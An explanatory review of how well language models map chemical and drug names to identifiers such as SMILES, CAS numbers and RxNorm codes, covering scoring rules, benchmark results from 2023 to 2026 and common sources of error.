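# How accurately language models map chemical and drug names to identifiers, with and without lookup tools

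## Names, identifiers and how a mapping is scored

Chemical name resolution means working out which substance a name refers to and giving its identifier, a string or number that stands for one substance or drug concept. Most substances have many names. Aspirin is also called acetylsalicylic acid and 2-acetoxybenzoic acid, and is sold under the brand name Ecotrin. A program that compares these names letter by letter would treat them as four different substances. Databases and rule-based naming programs resolved names long before large language models existed, but people now give chemical and drug names to language models too. A model that proposes a synthesis or checks a medication list must resolve each name correctly for the rest of its output to be right.

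A language model can map a name to an identifier from what it retained in training (unaided recall), or it can call a lookup tool, which either parses the name using naming rules or searches a database. Even with a tool, some names get a wrong identifier or none, and the share that do is the residual error. The measured error rate, with or without a tool, depends on the kind of name, the kind of identifier, and what the scorer accepts as correct.

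### The labels of one drug

A systematic name follows the rules of IUPAC, the International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry, so a reader who knows the rules can draw the molecule from the name alone. ChEBI, a database of biologically interesting compounds at the European Molecular Biology Laboratory, lists aspirin as 2-(acetyloxy)benzoic acid. Benzoic acid is a six-carbon ring with an acid group, and aspirin has an acetyloxy group on the neighbouring ring carbon. The common name "aspirin" does not describe the molecule's structure. A trade name is a manufacturer's brand name for a product, which may contain more than one drug. Bayer Aspirin contains only aspirin, while Aggrenox contains aspirin and dipyridamole. Both brands appear in *ValueSet valueset NSAIDS example*, a working list of drug codes from HL7 International, a health-data standards body.

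SMILES represents a molecule's atoms and bonds in sequence as a line of text. In aspirin's string, CC(=O)OC1=CC=CC=C1C(=O)O (PubChemLite, *Aspirin*), each letter is an atom (hydrogens are left implicit), an equals sign is a double bond, parentheses enclose a branch, and the two 1s mark the atoms that bond to close the ring. An InChIKey is a 27-character code computed from the InChI, a longer standard description of the same structure. Baskaran, Chirsir and colleagues (2025) describe its three blocks in *Reporting Chemical Data in the Environmental Sciences*: fourteen letters for the molecular skeleton, ten mainly for stereochemistry (how the atoms sit in space), and one for charge.

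The remaining identifiers come from lists that organizations maintain. The Chemical Abstracts Service (CAS), a division of the American Chemical Society, assigns CAS numbers and lists aspirin as 50-78-2. An RxNorm code, or RxCUI, is a number in the US National Library of Medicine's drug vocabulary. NDCList's *Acetylsalicylic acid*, a third-party display of the library's data from June 2026, lists aspirin as an ingredient under 1191. Anatomical Therapeutic Chemical (ATC) codes classify drugs by the part of the body they act on and by what they treat. NCATS, a centre within the US National Institutes of Health, keeps a record for aspirin that includes its ATC codes and structure.

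| Kind of label | Aspirin | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Systematic name | 2-(acetyloxy)benzoic acid | ChEBI |
| Common name | aspirin | CAS |
| Trade name | Bayer Aspirin | HL7 International |
| SMILES | CC(=O)OC1=CC=CC=C1C(=O)O | PubChemLite |
| InChIKey | BSYNRYMUTXBXSQ-UHFFFAOYSA-N | ChEBI, NCATS |
| CAS number | 50-78-2 | CAS |
| RxNorm ingredient code | 1191 | NDCList |
| ATC codes | A01AD05, B01AC06, N02BA01 | NCATS |

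Aspirin as a single ingredient has three ATC codes, one for each use: A01AD05 for local treatment of the mouth, B01AC06 for preventing blood clots and N02BA01 for pain. WHOCC, the Oslo centre that maintains the classification for the World Health Organization, normally allows one code per route of administration, but makes an exception for aspirin because doctors use it so widely against both clots and pain. Each country decides which code a product gets, based on the product's main indication. Chemical knowledge is therefore not enough to determine the ATC code for the name "aspirin" alone.

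A single code can also cover more than one substance. WHOCC classifies lysine acetylsalicylate, a salt with its own structure, under the same code as aspirin. WHOCC's *atc ddd index* ranks painkillers and classifies a product that combines them under the highest-ranked one. Paracetamol (acetaminophen in the United States) outranks aspirin, so a tablet that contains both has a paracetamol code.

### Identifiers to work out and identifiers to remember

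SMILES and InChIKey depend only on the structure. Since a systematic name determines the structure, anyone who can apply the naming rules can work out the SMILES from the name, even for a molecule nobody has written about. A CAS number, by contrast, does not encode the chemistry, as Jacobs, Williams and colleagues (2022) note in *CAS Common Chemistry in 2021*. Neither do RxNorm codes or the concept numbers in OMOP, a common format for health-record data. A model cannot work out these identifiers by reasoning, so it must have memorised them or look them up.

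A model cannot learn most CAS numbers from public text. CAS counts more than 300 million substances in its registry, but its free database covers nearly 500,000. Baskaran and colleagues write that only proprietary tools give an authoritative CAS number for the rest. Public training text may contain aspirin's number thousands of times but never include the number of an obscure intermediate.

InChIKeys and common names don't fit this division neatly. An InChIKey follows from the structure, but through a hash, a scrambling calculation that nobody does by hand, so a model that gives a correct one without tools has most likely memorised it. The hash can't be reversed either, so a reader who has only the InChIKey needs a database to recover the molecule. With a common name such as "aspirin", a model can work out a SMILES string only from a remembered structure, and for a drug this famous it may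 simply remember the string. A correct SMILES for aspirin is therefore poor evidence that a model can read chemical names.

Registry numbers also go out of date. The insecticide DDT has the current CAS number 50-29-3 and a deleted one, 1081843-15-3, and Baskaran and colleagues report that both still appear in databases and publications. Jacobs and colleagues explain that duplicates can arise when CAS registers a substance under a trade name before anyone has disclosed its structure, then later finds that it already had a number. They also warn that many free chemistry websites list CAS numbers that did not come from CAS, and that these include significant errors. Microsoft Excel can introduce errors too, by converting CAS numbers to dates. For example, it can turn dichloromethane's number, 75-09-2, into 2 September 1975. If a test set is built from sources with these problems, correct answers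 can be scored as wrong.

### The levels of RxNorm

RxNorm exists because hospitals and pharmacies record the same medicine in incompatible ways. The National Library of Medicine's *RxNorm Overview* gives an example in which source vocabularies contribute "NAPROXEN 250MG TAB,UD", "naproxen@250 mg@ORAL@TABLET" and several other strings. The library groups them into one concept, names it "Naproxen 250 MG Oral Tablet" and gives it the code 198013. It then creates more general concepts, such as "Naproxen 250 MG" and "Naproxen", and links them all.

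One medicine therefore has codes at several levels, and "the RxNorm code for aspirin" is ambiguous until someone names the level.

| Level | Concept | RxNorm code |
|---|---|---|
| Ingredient | aspirin | 1191 |
| Multiple ingredients | aspirin / dipyridamole | 226716 |
| Brand name | Bayer Aspirin | 215568 |
| Product with strength and form | aspirin 325 MG Oral Tablet | 212033 |
| Branded product with strength and form | aspirin 325 MG Oral Tablet [Bayer Aspirin] | 211874 |

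The code for the unbranded tablet comes from NDCList's *NDC Directory Crossover & Product Mapping*, which links that tablet to 175 manufactured products. The other codes come from the HL7 International list. There is also a level for the precise ingredient, usually a particular salt. For example, the National Library of Medicine's *Appendix 5* distinguishes fluoxetine from fluoxetine hydrochloride.

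Brand names are hard to map to identifiers. The HL7 International list has at least eight Bayer Aspirin products, from an 81 mg chewable tablet to a 650 mg oral tablet, so a clinical note that mentions only "Bayer Aspirin" can't be mapped to a single product code. Products with similar brand names can also have different ingredients. Excedrin tablets contain acetaminophen, aspirin and caffeine, while Excedrin Back & Body has no caffeine.

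Some names have no proper RxNorm code. The vocabulary covers prescription drugs and many over-the-counter drugs sold in the United States, but not foods, dietary supplements or medical devices. The National Library of Medicine gives normalised names to only about 60% of the drug names it receives. The rest are out of scope or too ambiguous, and the codes attached to out-of-scope names are temporary. The library never reuses the codes for normalised names, and it remaps, splits or archives them only in exceptional cases.

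### The CAS check digit

A CAS number has up to ten digits in three groups, and CAS calculates the last digit from the others. WebElements' *CAS Registry number* sets out the weights: starting from the digit just left of the check digit and moving left, multiply by 1, 2, 3 and so on. The last digit of the total is the check digit. For aspirin, 50-78-2, the sum is

8×1 + 7×2 + 0×3 + 5×4 = 42,

which ends in 2, as it should.

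Suppose a typist swaps two digits and writes 50-87-2. The sum becomes 7×1 + 8×2 + 0×3 + 5×4 = 43, so the check digit should be 3, not 2, and the mismatch reveals the error. The check detects any swap of two different neighbouring digits before the check digit. Their weights differ by one, so the swap changes the total by the difference between the digits, which is never a multiple of ten.

Invented numbers are harder to catch because one of the ten possible final digits is valid for any set of earlier digits, so about one in ten randomly invented numbers passes the check. A model that has learned the arithmetic could invent numbers that always pass.

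The check cannot detect a real number that belongs to another substance. If a model answers "aspirin" with 50-29-3, the sum is 9 + 4 + 0 + 20 = 33 and the number is valid, but it is DDT's. A single wrong digit can cause this kind of error. Changing the 7 in aspirin's number, 50-78-2, to a 2 lowers the sum from 42 to 32, which leaves the check digit the same and gives 50-28-2, the CAS number of the hormone estradiol. Deleted numbers, including DDT's old one, also pass the check.

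### What counts as a correct answer

Exact string match is the simplest rule: the answer must equal the reference character for character. It suits CAS numbers and RxNorm codes, which have one spelling each, provided the scorer has fixed the level and checked for replaced codes. It suits SMILES badly, because a SMILES string can start from any atom and one molecule has many valid strings. Three public databases make the point with aspirin:

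- PubChemLite: CC(=O)OC1=CC=CC=C1C(=O)O
- ChEBI: CC(=O)Oc1ccccc1C(=O)O
- NCATS: CC(=O)OC1=CC=CC=C1C(O)=O

The PubChemLite, ChEBI and NCATS records for aspirin all have the same InChIKey. If PubChemLite's structure string were the answer key, exact matching would mark the ChEBI and NCATS strings wrong.

Canonicalisation removes the problem by using a program to read each string, build the molecule and write it out again in one standard form. The scorer then compares the results. Both strings must go through the same program, since Baskaran and colleagues caution that toolkits do not use terms such as "canonical" consistently. Matching InChIKeys avoids this inconsistency, because everyone computes standard InChIs with the same algorithm. It is slightly more lenient, because the algorithm gives the same identifier to some forms of a molecule that differ only in the position of a hydrogen atom.

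Neither rule accepts a salt as a match for its parent drug. NCATS has a separate record for aspirin sodium, and its InChIKey, JZLOKWGVGHYBKD-UHFFFAOYSA-M, differs from aspirin's even in the skeleton block. Whether that should count as an error depends on the purpose. The difference matters when weighing out powder, because aspirin sodium has a molecular weight of about 202 and aspirin about 180, but it probably doesn't matter when checking for a drug allergy. Lenient scorers remove the sodium and neutralise the molecule before comparing.

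A scorer who compares only the first block of the InChIKey ignores stereochemistry, and so accepts the mirror image of the right molecule. This makes no difference for aspirin, which has no mirror-image forms, but it can matter for toxicity. Baskaran and colleagues cite a study in which one mirror-image form of 6PPD-quinone, a pollutant that comes from a tyre additive, was more toxic than the other.

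When a model outputs a name rather than a structure, the fairest test is usually a round-trip check, in which a parser converts the name back to a structure and the scorer compares it with the original. Runcie, Deane and Imrie (2025) adopted this rule in *Assessing the Chemical Intelligence of Large Language Models* because they judged the usual rule, an exact match to the name in the PubChem database, too strict. ChEBI's 2-(acetyloxy)benzoic acid and PubChemLite's 2-acetyloxybenzoic acid differ only by a pair of brackets, but exact matching would reject one of them. Runcie and colleagues count a name as correct if OPSIN, an open-source parser, converts it to the intended structure. They accept names that break IUPAC's conventions on which group takes priority, on the grounds that such names reflect the same understanding of the molecule. This is reasonable for testing comprehension, but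 it is a poor way to test whether a name could go on an official label. The check also marks a good name as wrong if the parser cannot read it.

A mistake in Baskaran and colleagues' paper shows why the round trip is useful. To illustrate how IUPAC names vary between databases, they give two names for DDT. The first, 1,1′-(2,2,2-trichloroethane-1,1-diyl)bis(4-chlorobenzene), correctly describes DDT, which has five chlorine atoms. The second, which they attribute to PubChem, is 1,2,4-trichloro-3-(2,4,6-trichlorophenyl)benzene. It describes PCB 150, an industrial pollutant they discuss a little earlier, which has six chlorine atoms. Comparing the names as text shows only that they differ, as two correct names for one substance often do, whereas a parser would return two different molecules.

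Scoring medication text requires further measures because a model may return too many or too few codes. Precision (P) is the share of returned codes that are correct. Recall (R) is the share of codes in the answer key that the model found. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2PR/(P + R). For example, if a note mentions Aggrenox and the model returns only aspirin, one of the drug's two ingredients, scoring by ingredient gives a precision of 1/1, a recall of 1/2 and an F1 of 0.67. The same answer scores zero if the answer key contains only the combination code, 226716.

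A model that leaves many names blank can also have the same F1 as one that gives many wrong codes. For example, suppose there are 100 drug names with one correct code each. One model answers 60, gets 56 right and leaves 40 blank. Another answers all 100 and gets 70 right. Both have an F1 of 0.70, but the first gives 4 wrong codes and the second gives 30.

| | Right | Wrong | Missing | Precision | Recall | F1 |
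|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious model | 56 | 4 | 40 | 93% | 56% | 0.70 |
| Bold model | 70 | 30 | 0 | 70% | 70% | 0.70 |

The two models have the same F1 score, and the bold model's plain accuracy (right answers out of 100) is 14 points higher. But the bold model put 30 wrong codes into the record, and the cautious one put in 4. A pharmacist can see a blank and fill it in, but a wrong code looks like any other, and the software that reads it will check doses and interactions for a drug the patient is not taking. For a name outside RxNorm's scope, such as a dietary supplement, a blank may be the correct answer, and counting every blank as a failure rewards guessing.

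## Turning systematic names into structures without tools

To convert a systematic name to SMILES, a language model must first find the parent skeleton, the ring or chain that the rest of the name modifies. It must then attach each substituent (side group) at the position its number indicates. Finally, it must write the resulting molecular graph, the atoms and the bonds between them, as one line of text. A mistake at any stage produces the wrong molecule, usually with no visible sign of the error.

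### A worked conversion

One systematic name for aspirin, 2-acetyloxybenzoic acid, is short enough to convert by hand. The name ends with the parent, benzoic acid, which is a ring of six carbons with alternating double bonds and an acid group, C(=O)O, on one carbon. Chemists number that carbon 1 and count around the ring. The "acetyloxy" part is an acetyl group, CC(=O), followed by a linking oxygen, and the 2 means it is attached to the carbon next to position 1.

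SMILES has no position numbers, so the model has to choose a route through the molecule and turn every position into a place in the string. One route starts at the far end of the acetyloxy group:

| Piece of the string | Part of the molecule |
|---|---|
| CC(=O)O | the acetyloxy group, ending with its linking oxygen |
| C1 | the ring carbon at position 2 (the 1 marks where the ring will close, not position 1) |
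| =CC=CC | positions 3, 4, 5 and 6 |
| =C1 | position 1, which bonds back to position 2 and closes the ring |
| C(=O)O | the acid group on position 1 |

Joined together, the pieces give CC(=O)OC1=CC=CC=C1C(=O)O, the PubChemLite string for aspirin.

If the model reads the 2 as a 3, the acetyloxy group moves one carbon further from the acid group, and the string becomes CC(=O)OC1=CC=CC(=C1)C(=O)O. This string is valid, so software that checks SMILES for errors will accept it, but it represents 3-acetyloxybenzoic acid, a different compound with the same atoms and molecular weight as aspirin.

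The two strings differ by a single pair of brackets, so a model could read the 2 correctly and still produce the same wrong compound by adding a stray pair of brackets while writing the ring. The final string alone doesn't show whether the model misread the name or miswrote the structure.

### Scores from 2023 to 2025

In 2023 general-purpose models could rarely turn a systematic name into the correct structure. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *What can Large Language Models do in chemistry?*, gave five models 100 names from PubChem, told them to return only the answer, and counted exact matches with the reference SMILES. The best average accuracy over five runs was 1.4%, from GPT-4 with five solved examples in the prompt. Without examples GPT-4 scored 0.8%, and three of the other models got nothing right. STOUT, a neural network built only to translate between names and SMILES, scored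 70%.

In one of its wrong answers, GPT-4 converted ethyl 2-acetyl-3-aminobut-2-enoate to CCOC(=O)C=C(C)C(=N)C, which begins with the right ester group but has two oxygens instead of three.

*LlaSMol* (Yu, Baker and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus on up to 500 PubChem names each, again with exact matching. GPT-4 converted 3.3% of the names correctly and Claude 3 Opus 17.7%. But 84.2% of GPT-4's answers were valid SMILES, so about four in five were valid but didn't match the named molecule. Discarding invalid strings would have removed only about one in six of its errors.

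The same researchers showed that a small model can learn the task from examples. The released version of Mistral 7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, converted none of the names. After they trained it on 3.3 million chemistry questions and answers, which covered four kinds of name conversion and ten other tasks, it converted 70.1%. STOUT converted 73.5% on the same test.

By 2025 some general-purpose models had improved considerably too. *Chem-R* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reused the 100 test names from Guo and colleagues' benchmark and converted all SMILES to canonical form before comparing them. *SpecMol* (Shen, Xie and colleagues, 2025) tested other models on a different 100 names and compared InChIKeys. Both teams also built their own chemistry models, called Chem-R and SpecMol.

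| Model | Type | Names correct, Wang and colleagues | Names correct, Shen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | general | 2% | |
| DeepSeek-R1 | general | 9% | |
| DeepSeek-V3 | general | | 12% |
| o3-mini | general | | 18% |
| GPT-5 | general | | 28% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | general | 33% | |
| Gemini 3 Flash | general | | 33% |
| ether0 | chemistry | 29% | |
| SpecMol | chemistry | | 45% |
| Chem-R | chemistry | 47% | |
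| ChemDFM-v2.0 | chemistry | | 78% |

Each test used only 100 names, so small gaps, such as the five points between GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, could easily be due to chance. The lead of ChemDFM-v2.0, a 14-billion-parameter model, is far too large to be chance, but it still did worse than the rule-based parser OPSIN, which converted 98% of the same names.

ChemDFM's score may still be slightly too high. Shen and colleagues split their data by core ring framework so that SpecMol couldn't learn from molecules closely related to the test molecules. They couldn't control the training data of ChemDFM or the general models, which may have included some of the test molecules.

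Wang and colleagues' experiments suggest why chemistry training helps so much. They trained Chem-R in three stages: plain question-and-answer pairs, including about 920,000 names with their SMILES; written-out reasoning; and reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. Averaged over converting names to SMILES and SMILES to names, the finished model scored 0.49. A version with only the question-and-answer stage scored 0.52, while a version that skipped it scored 0.14. For this task, then, the model's accuracy came almost entirely from practice on a very large number of pairs, and the reasoning stages brought no gain.

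### Reading the name and writing the structure

These scores don't show whether a model misread the name or miswrote the structure. In *Molecular Representations for Large Language Models* (May 2026), Runcie, Imrie and Deane separated these errors by asking for the same structures in more than one format. They used 9,201 molecules added to PubChem between October and December 2025, after GPT-5's release, so the model was unlikely to have memorised them. They gave GPT-5 no tools and counted an answer as correct if its canonical SMILES matched the original molecule's.

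The researchers invented one of the formats, MolJSON. It lists a molecule's atoms, each with a label and an element, and then its bonds, each as a pair of atom labels and a bond type. The order of the entries makes no difference.

| GPT-5 starts from | Correct when writing SMILES | Correct when writing MolJSON |
|---|---|---|
| Systematic name | 43.7% | 71.0% |
| SMILES | | 92.3% |
| MolJSON | 48.3% | |

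Changing only the output format cut GPT-5's failures from 56% of names to 29%, so for at least a quarter of the names, it could work out the right structure but didn't write it correctly in SMILES. When GPT-5 started from a complete list of atoms and bonds, with no name to interpret, it still wrote the correct SMILES less than half the time (bottom row). Better reading of names would therefore have added only a few points to its SMILES score.

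The figures also suggest that some molecules are hard both to read and to write. If GPT-5 reads 71% of names correctly and writes 48.3% of structures correctly, and the two kinds of error are independent, it should convert about 0.71 × 0.483 = 34% of names to SMILES correctly. It actually converts almost ten percentage points more, as it would if the errors tended to occur on the same molecules.

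One of GPT-5's MolJSON answers helps to explain why the list is easier. The name was 1-(3-methoxypyrrolidin-2-yl)ethanone. Pyrrolidine is a five-membered ring containing one nitrogen, and GPT-5 labelled the ring atoms N1, C2, C3, C4 and C5, following the numbering used in the name. Placing the methoxy group at position 3 then took one entry, a bond between C3 and the group's oxygen. A SMILES string would not include the position number, so the model would have to express it through the order of the letters and the placement of brackets and ring marks, which is where the aspirin example went wrong.

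The length of the answer may also help explain the gap. A MolJSON answer is much longer than a SMILES string, and writing out each atom and bond may let the model work through the structure as it goes. Runcie and colleagues suggest that the labels may help GPT-5 reason about the molecule. If so, part of the 27-point gain comes from extra working rather than an easier format. The extra working would not explain the poor result from MolJSON to SMILES, though, because there the model was given the finished structure.

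Accuracy was lower for other formats than for SMILES. In a smaller test with 420 molecules, the researchers asked GPT-5-mini, a smaller version of the model, for an InChI 2,100 times, starting from five different formats. It never gave the right one. Most answers were blank, and of the 36 valid InChIs it produced, 30 were for methane, the simplest organic molecule. It did little better with SELFIES, a format designed so that every well-formed string decodes to a possible molecule. It got 13 of 2,100 answers right, all for unbranched molecules without rings.

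Models probably do worse with SELFIES than with SMILES partly because SELFIES is rare in public data, but training does not remove the difference. When Yu and colleagues trained Mistral on SELFIES instead of SMILES, every string it wrote was valid, but its accuracy on names fell from 70.1% to 47.7%. They suspect that SELFIES strings are harder to get right because they are longer. MolJSON is even longer, so length can't fully explain the difference.

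Anyone who needs SMILES from a model without a name parser is better off asking it for a list of atoms and bonds and using chemistry software to convert the list. The software follows fixed rules, so the model no longer has to write the SMILES string, which is the step it does worst.

### Size, rings and fused rings

Among the molecules without rings in the set of 9,201, GPT-5's accuracy fell as the number of atoms grew. It fell steeply when GPT-5 wrote SMILES and much more gradually when it wrote MolJSON, so the errors on these molecules came mainly from writing out the structure.

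Models had more trouble reading the names of molecules with multiple rings. When they converted names to MolJSON, accuracy was similar for molecules with no rings and one ring, then fell sharply for those with two and three. Runcie and colleagues traced this fall to fused rings, which share a bond, like the two six-carbon rings in naphthalene. Accuracy from names to SMILES followed a similar pattern but was lower, because models also made errors when writing SMILES.

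Fused rings such as naphthalene have awkward numbering. Chemists number naphthalene's carbons around the outside, but label the two where the rings meet 4a and 8a. A model that counts every carbon from position 1 will place "5" one carbon too early, at 4a. Plain counting works for a single ring, such as the one in aspirin.

Two further experiments measured reading and writing separately. To test reading, the researchers showed GPT-5 molecules with exactly two halogen atoms (fluorine, chlorine, bromine or iodine) and asked for the number of bonds on the shortest path between them. They used 2,919 molecules, and each answer was a single number, so the model didn't have to write a structure. To test writing, they gave the model 494 sets of conditions, such as having two rings of given sizes and halogens at given distances from each other, and for each set asked for any molecule that met the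 conditions, without providing a structure to read.

| Format | Reading, no fused rings | Reading, fused rings | Writing, two separate rings | Writing, two fused rings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systematic name | 96.9% | 66.2% | 70.0% | 56.4% |
| SMILES | 94.8% | 89.3% | 64.0% | 41.5% |
| MolJSON | 98.5% | 98.5% | 96.0% | 91.5% |

GPT-5 thus read names without fused rings very well, at least well enough to trace a path through the molecule. Fused rings lowered its score by about 30 points with names, but by only five with SMILES and not at all with MolJSON. The model can therefore follow these molecules, and the difficulty comes from how names describe them.

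Writing SMILES was harder than reading it even for simple molecules. GPT-5 met the conditions 89% of the time for molecules with no rings and 67% for those with one. The one-ring figure may exaggerate the problem, since the rings had up to 27 atoms, far more than in most drugs, and writing one correctly means counting a long run of identical letters. In the main conversion test, the researchers found no structural feature that accounted for the SMILES errors. However, SMILES answers were invalid more often than names or MolJSON, which suggests that the notation's rules cause some of the errors.

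Smaller models had the same weaknesses, but more severe. On the reading test, GPT-5-mini scored 81.9% for names without fused rings and 42.1% for names with them. GPT-5-nano, the smallest version, failed all 94 attempts to write a molecule with two fused rings in SMILES, but succeeded in 13.8% of attempts with MolJSON. Claude Haiku 4.5 also did better with MolJSON on the set of 420 molecules, so the advantage was not limited to OpenAI's models.

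### What the 43.7% leaves out

Runcie and colleagues removed all molecules with stereochemistry from the test, along with salts, mixtures, isotope labels, radicals and inorganic elements, all of which make real names difficult. Many drug names include R and S labels for stereochemistry, and the model must convert each label to the right mark in the SMILES string. One wrong mark gives a different molecule, so GPT-5 would probably score lower on a typical list of drugs.

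The choice of molecules also made the test easier in one respect, because they had fewer rings, and fewer fused rings, than a set made up mostly of drugs would have. The researchers sampled almost equally from every size between 10 and 30 atoms (not counting hydrogen) and from every ring count between zero and three, so about a quarter of the molecules had no rings.

However, GPT-5 scored 43.7% at low reasoning effort, a setting that restricts how much working a model does before it answers, so the figure is best not taken as its limit. More effort might have raised the score considerably. The best evidence comes from ChemIQ, a test set published by Runcie and colleagues in 2025, which includes the reverse task of writing a name for a given SMILES string. On 100 drug-like molecules, OpenAI's o3-mini named 10% correctly at low effort, 18% at medium and 29% at high. These results don't show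 how much GPT-5 would gain when converting names to SMILES.

### From structures back to names

At their highest reasoning settings, the reasoning models in ChemIQ correctly named between 29% and 44% of the 100 molecules, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest. GPT-4o, which does not reason at length before answering, named none correctly. The molecules had at most 30 non-hydrogen atoms and no stereochemistry. ChemIQ scored the names using the round-trip check with OPSIN.

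Smaller tests within ChemIQ show that the models were better at identifying the parts of a molecule than at numbering them. At medium and high effort, o3-mini correctly named about 80% of molecules with six different chemical groups attached to a benzene ring. For molecules with three halogens attached to a ring system, it was right at least 80% of the time on benzene and pyridine, which have one ring, but only about 20% of the time on naphthalene and quinoline, which have two fused rings. These sets are small, with 20 molecules for each ring system, but the difference is large and agrees with the later results for GPT-5.

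### Why GPT-5's scores differ

GPT-5 converted 28% of names to SMILES in the test by Shen and colleagues and 43.7% in the test by Runcie and colleagues. The margin of error on 100 names is about nine points either way, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap of nearly 16 points.

Harder names probably explain part of the difference. Shen and colleagues did not exclude stereochemistry, and one of their examples has several stereocentres, atoms whose spatial arrangement the name must specify. STOUT was tested on all three sets of names, which allows a rough comparison. It converted 70% of the names used by Guo and colleagues and 73.5% of those used by Yu and colleagues, but only 59% of those used by Shen and colleagues.

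Results in the reverse direction, from SMILES to names, suggest that another factor also contributed. GPT-5 scored 6% in Shen and colleagues' test and 43.5% in Runcie and colleagues' test, even though both teams used a round-trip check. A difference in molecules could explain a gap that wide only if one set was very difficult.

The way each team ran the model may be responsible. Shen and colleagues don't give a reasoning effort for GPT-5, and they set the same maximum answer length for every model on a given task. A limit long enough for a model that answers immediately could cut off a reasoning model before it finishes. In one ChemIQ setting, Gemini 2.5 Pro used about 12,000 tokens (fragments of words) of reasoning per answer. Answer format can also matter. DeepSeek-R1's overall ChemIQ score rose from 24% to 50% when the researchers used a program to extract its answers from badly formatted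 replies, although most of that gain came from questions other than naming. Shen and colleagues marked an answer wrong if their program couldn't read it.

GPT-5's scores of 28% and 43.7% therefore apply only to the conditions under which it was tested. Ranking models within one test is more reliable than comparing scores between tests. Scores also become outdated as models improve. On the benchmark from Guo and colleagues, the best general-purpose score rose from 1.4% with GPT-4 in 2023 to 33% with Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025. The most recent general-purpose models covered here are GPT-5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, which newer models have since replaced.

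## Recognising common and trade names without tools

A model can't use naming rules to work out a drug's structure from its common or trade name. It has to guess unless it learned during training which structure "sildenafil" refers to, and that Viagra is a trade name for sildenafil.

Many drug names contain a clue to the drug's class. The World Health Organization standardises endings for related drugs, so "-cillin" marks a group of antibiotics and "-afil" marks drugs that act like sildenafil. Tadalafil shares sildenafil's ending but has a very different structure, so the ending is little help in writing a SMILES string. But it helps a model write plausible sentences about a drug it doesn't know, which makes missing knowledge harder to spot.

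### Name frequency

If these links come from memory, models should do better with names that appear often in training text. Trade names should then be much harder than generic names, the common names that stay the same whoever makes the drug. Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Surprisingly Fragile to Drug Names in Biomedical Benchmarks*, counted how often both kinds of name appear in four public collections of training text.

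| Collection | Median count, generic names | Median count, brand names |
|---|---|---|
| Dolma | 136,682 | 698 |
| RedPajama | 42,549 | 84 |
| The Pile | 28,074 | 19 |
| C4 | 5,454 | 26 |

In Dolma, the typical generic name appears almost 200 times as often as the typical brand name. The averages are much closer, at about 564,000 occurrences for generic names and 234,000 for brand names, because a few brand names are extremely common.

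*What's in a Name?* (Mo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether frequency affects what a model knows. The study replaced the stem, the ending or both in 653 real drug names with invented syllables. Ampicillin, for example, could become "dimicillin", which keeps only the real ending. Models had to choose the drug's definition from four options. Suppose a model gives the right definition a probability of 0.9 for the real name, 0.5 when only the ending is real, 0.2 when only the stem is real and 0.1 when neither is. The real name adds 0.8 over a fully invented one. The ending alone accounts for 0.4 of that and the stem alone for 0.1. The other 0.3 appears only when both parts are present, and Mo and colleagues treat it as knowledge of the specific drug.

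*When a model reads a drug's class from its name* (Ai2, 2026) compares these scores with how often each drug name appears in the training text of OLMo 3 7B Instruct, a small model whose developer, Ai2, publishes all its training text. Drug-specific knowledge rose with name frequency, but the rank correlation was only 0.17 on the multiple-choice task and 0.19 on open-ended questions. Reliance on the name's ending fell with frequency on the multiple-choice task (−0.21) but had no significant relationship with frequency on the open-ended one. The paper's summary, that the model relies more on the ending for rarer drugs, slightly overstates these results.

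These correlations leave out the drugs for which the real name did not reliably score better than nonsense, 384 of the 653 on the multiple-choice task. Many very rare names are probably among them, so the full effect of frequency may be larger. But rarity can't explain all 384, because only 243 of the 653 names appear fewer than 1,000 times in the training text. At least 141 of the 384 must therefore appear 1,000 times or more. Apparently, a model this small can retain little about a drug even when its name appears that often, though larger models may retain more.

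Mo and colleagues tested models on what a drug is and what it treats. To give a drug's structure, a model must also have been trained on text that includes the structure, which is less common. According to *Do LLMs Know When They Are Wrong About Molecules?* (2026), only a third of the test molecules from ESOL, a standard set of solubility measurements, occur as SMILES strings in the Dolma training corpus. A more direct test would compare name-to-SMILES accuracy with how often each name appears in training text, but nobody seems to have published one.

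### From common names to structures

In *ChemInsight*, Hu, Zou and colleagues (2026) asked ten models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, to translate common names such as "quinine" into systematic names and SMILES. Eight of the ten reasoned at length before answering. Accuracy ranged from 44.5% to 78.8% for systematic names and from 29.4% to 56.6% for SMILES. Hu and colleagues note that people with a search engine or standard chemistry software get almost all such questions right.

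These percentages come from only 30 questions on recognising structures, and Hu and colleagues don't say how many asked for a name and how many for SMILES. We can guess the number of SMILES questions from the scores, because the researchers asked each model every question eight times and averaged the results. If every answer was either right or wrong and all counted equally, 17 is the only number of questions up to 30 that could produce both 29.4% (40 of 136 answers) and 56.6% (77 of 136). That would leave at most 13 for systematic names. Repeating the questions makes a model's score on those compounds more reliable but adds no new compounds, so the margin of error on 17 questions could be as wide as 24 points either way.

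Scoring may also explain part of the gap between names and SMILES. Hu and colleagues converted SMILES answers to canonical form and required an exact match, but they used another language model to judge text answers, and it could give partial credit. Still, a gap in this direction is unsurprising. Reference pages often print a drug's systematic name beside its common name, so a model can recall it as text. A model that recalls the systematic name but not the SMILES must still convert one to the other, which GPT-5 did correctly for only 43.7% of the names in Runcie and colleagues' test.

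A larger test gives indirect evidence about older and smaller models. In *Same Molecule, Different Knowledge*, Saadi and Wang (2026) asked seven open models of 7 to 72 billion parameters the same questions about 896 approved drugs, identifying each drug by its common name, systematic name or SMILES string. One question was how many nitrogen atoms the molecule contains.

| Model | Correct from common name | Correct from systematic name | Correct from SMILES |
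|---|---|---|---|
| ChemDFM-v2.0-14B | 41.6% | 70.3% | 59.6% |
| Qwen2-72B | 40.0% | 51.8% | 61.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 33.3% | 59.2% | 65.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.7% | 49.9% | 38.4% |

A model that can't give the number of nitrogen atoms in a drug is unlikely to write its structure correctly. Some correct counts must be lucky guesses, because most drugs contain only a few nitrogens. But models also miscounted when given the full SMILES string, so a wrong count doesn't prove that the model failed to recall the structure.

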